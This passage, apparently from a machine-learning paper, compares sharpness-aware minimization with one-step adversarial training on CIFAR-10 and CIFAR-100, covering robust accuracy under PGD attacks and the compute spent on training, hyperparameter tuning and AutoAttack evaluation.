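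| Training | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10, PGD at 2/255 (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100, PGD at 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 (Wei and colleagues) | 94.7 | 15.6 | 78.7 | 6.5 |
| One-step adversarial, random start, 2/255 | 92.9 | 80.9 | 72.6 | 51.6 |

With the same number of gradients per update, one-step adversarial training gives 65 points more robust accuracy than SAM on CIFAR-10 and 45 more on CIFAR-100. SAM's clean accuracy is about two points higher on CIFAR-10 and six points higher on CIFAR-100. The comparison is imperfect because the SAM network was a PreActResNet-18, while the one-step network, from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, was a larger WideResNet-28-10. A WideResNet of that size reached 84.1% on CIFAR-100 with SAM in *EMASAM*'s experiments, so one-step training may reduce clean accuracy there by closer to eleven points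 than six. The difference in size can't explain the gap in robustness, though, since SAM helped a WideResNet even less than the smaller network. The one-step network also faced a stronger attack, with 50 steps and ten restarts, and trained for only 30 epochs.

Zhang and colleagues used ten attack steps even when they trained at 1/255. Extra steps help least at small perturbation budgets, because the loss is closest to linear there and a single step finds nearly the worst perturbation. Much of SAM's apparent compute saving at these budgets therefore comes from comparing it with adversarial training that used more steps than it needed.

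SAM's gain over SGD also looks smaller when both use the same amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained both for 100 epochs, which gave SAM twice the computation. *SAMPa* used 400 epochs for SGD and 200 for SAM, and SAM's lead in clean accuracy, averaged across five networks, was 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. These studies did not test whether longer SGD training also narrows the gap in robustness.

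### Tuning and evaluation

Choosing ρ usually takes more than one training run. *SAMPa* chose it from five values. Five SAM runs compute ten gradients for every one in a single SGD run, almost as many as one run of ten-step PGD training. *EMASAM* tried nine values of ρ three times each, so its search took as much computation as 27 SGD runs. A defender also can't choose ρ by clean accuracy alone, so every candidate needs testing under attack. *SAMPa* chose 0.05 for CIFAR-10, whereas the most robust of Zhang and colleagues' SAM networks used 0.5.

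In adversarial training, a natural starting value for ε is the size of the largest attack the defender expects, but finding a particular balance between clean and robust accuracy still requires trying several values. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues list eight adversarially trained networks with different values of ε. Training all eight with ten-step attacks takes as much compute as 88 SGD runs, while one-step attacks would reduce this to 16.

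Evaluation takes about the same compute however the network was trained, so it adds proportionally more to methods that need little training compute. Ten-step PGD on 10,000 test images takes 100,000 single-image gradients, equivalent to two epochs of SGD on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack takes far more. An image that survives it goes through 100 steps of the first attack and 100 for each of nine target classes in the second, or 1,000 gradients. If half the test images survive, they require 5 million gradients, equivalent to 100 epochs of SGD, before counting the other two attacks. Kim and colleagues' estimate for their survey works out to at least 39 GPU-hours per network.
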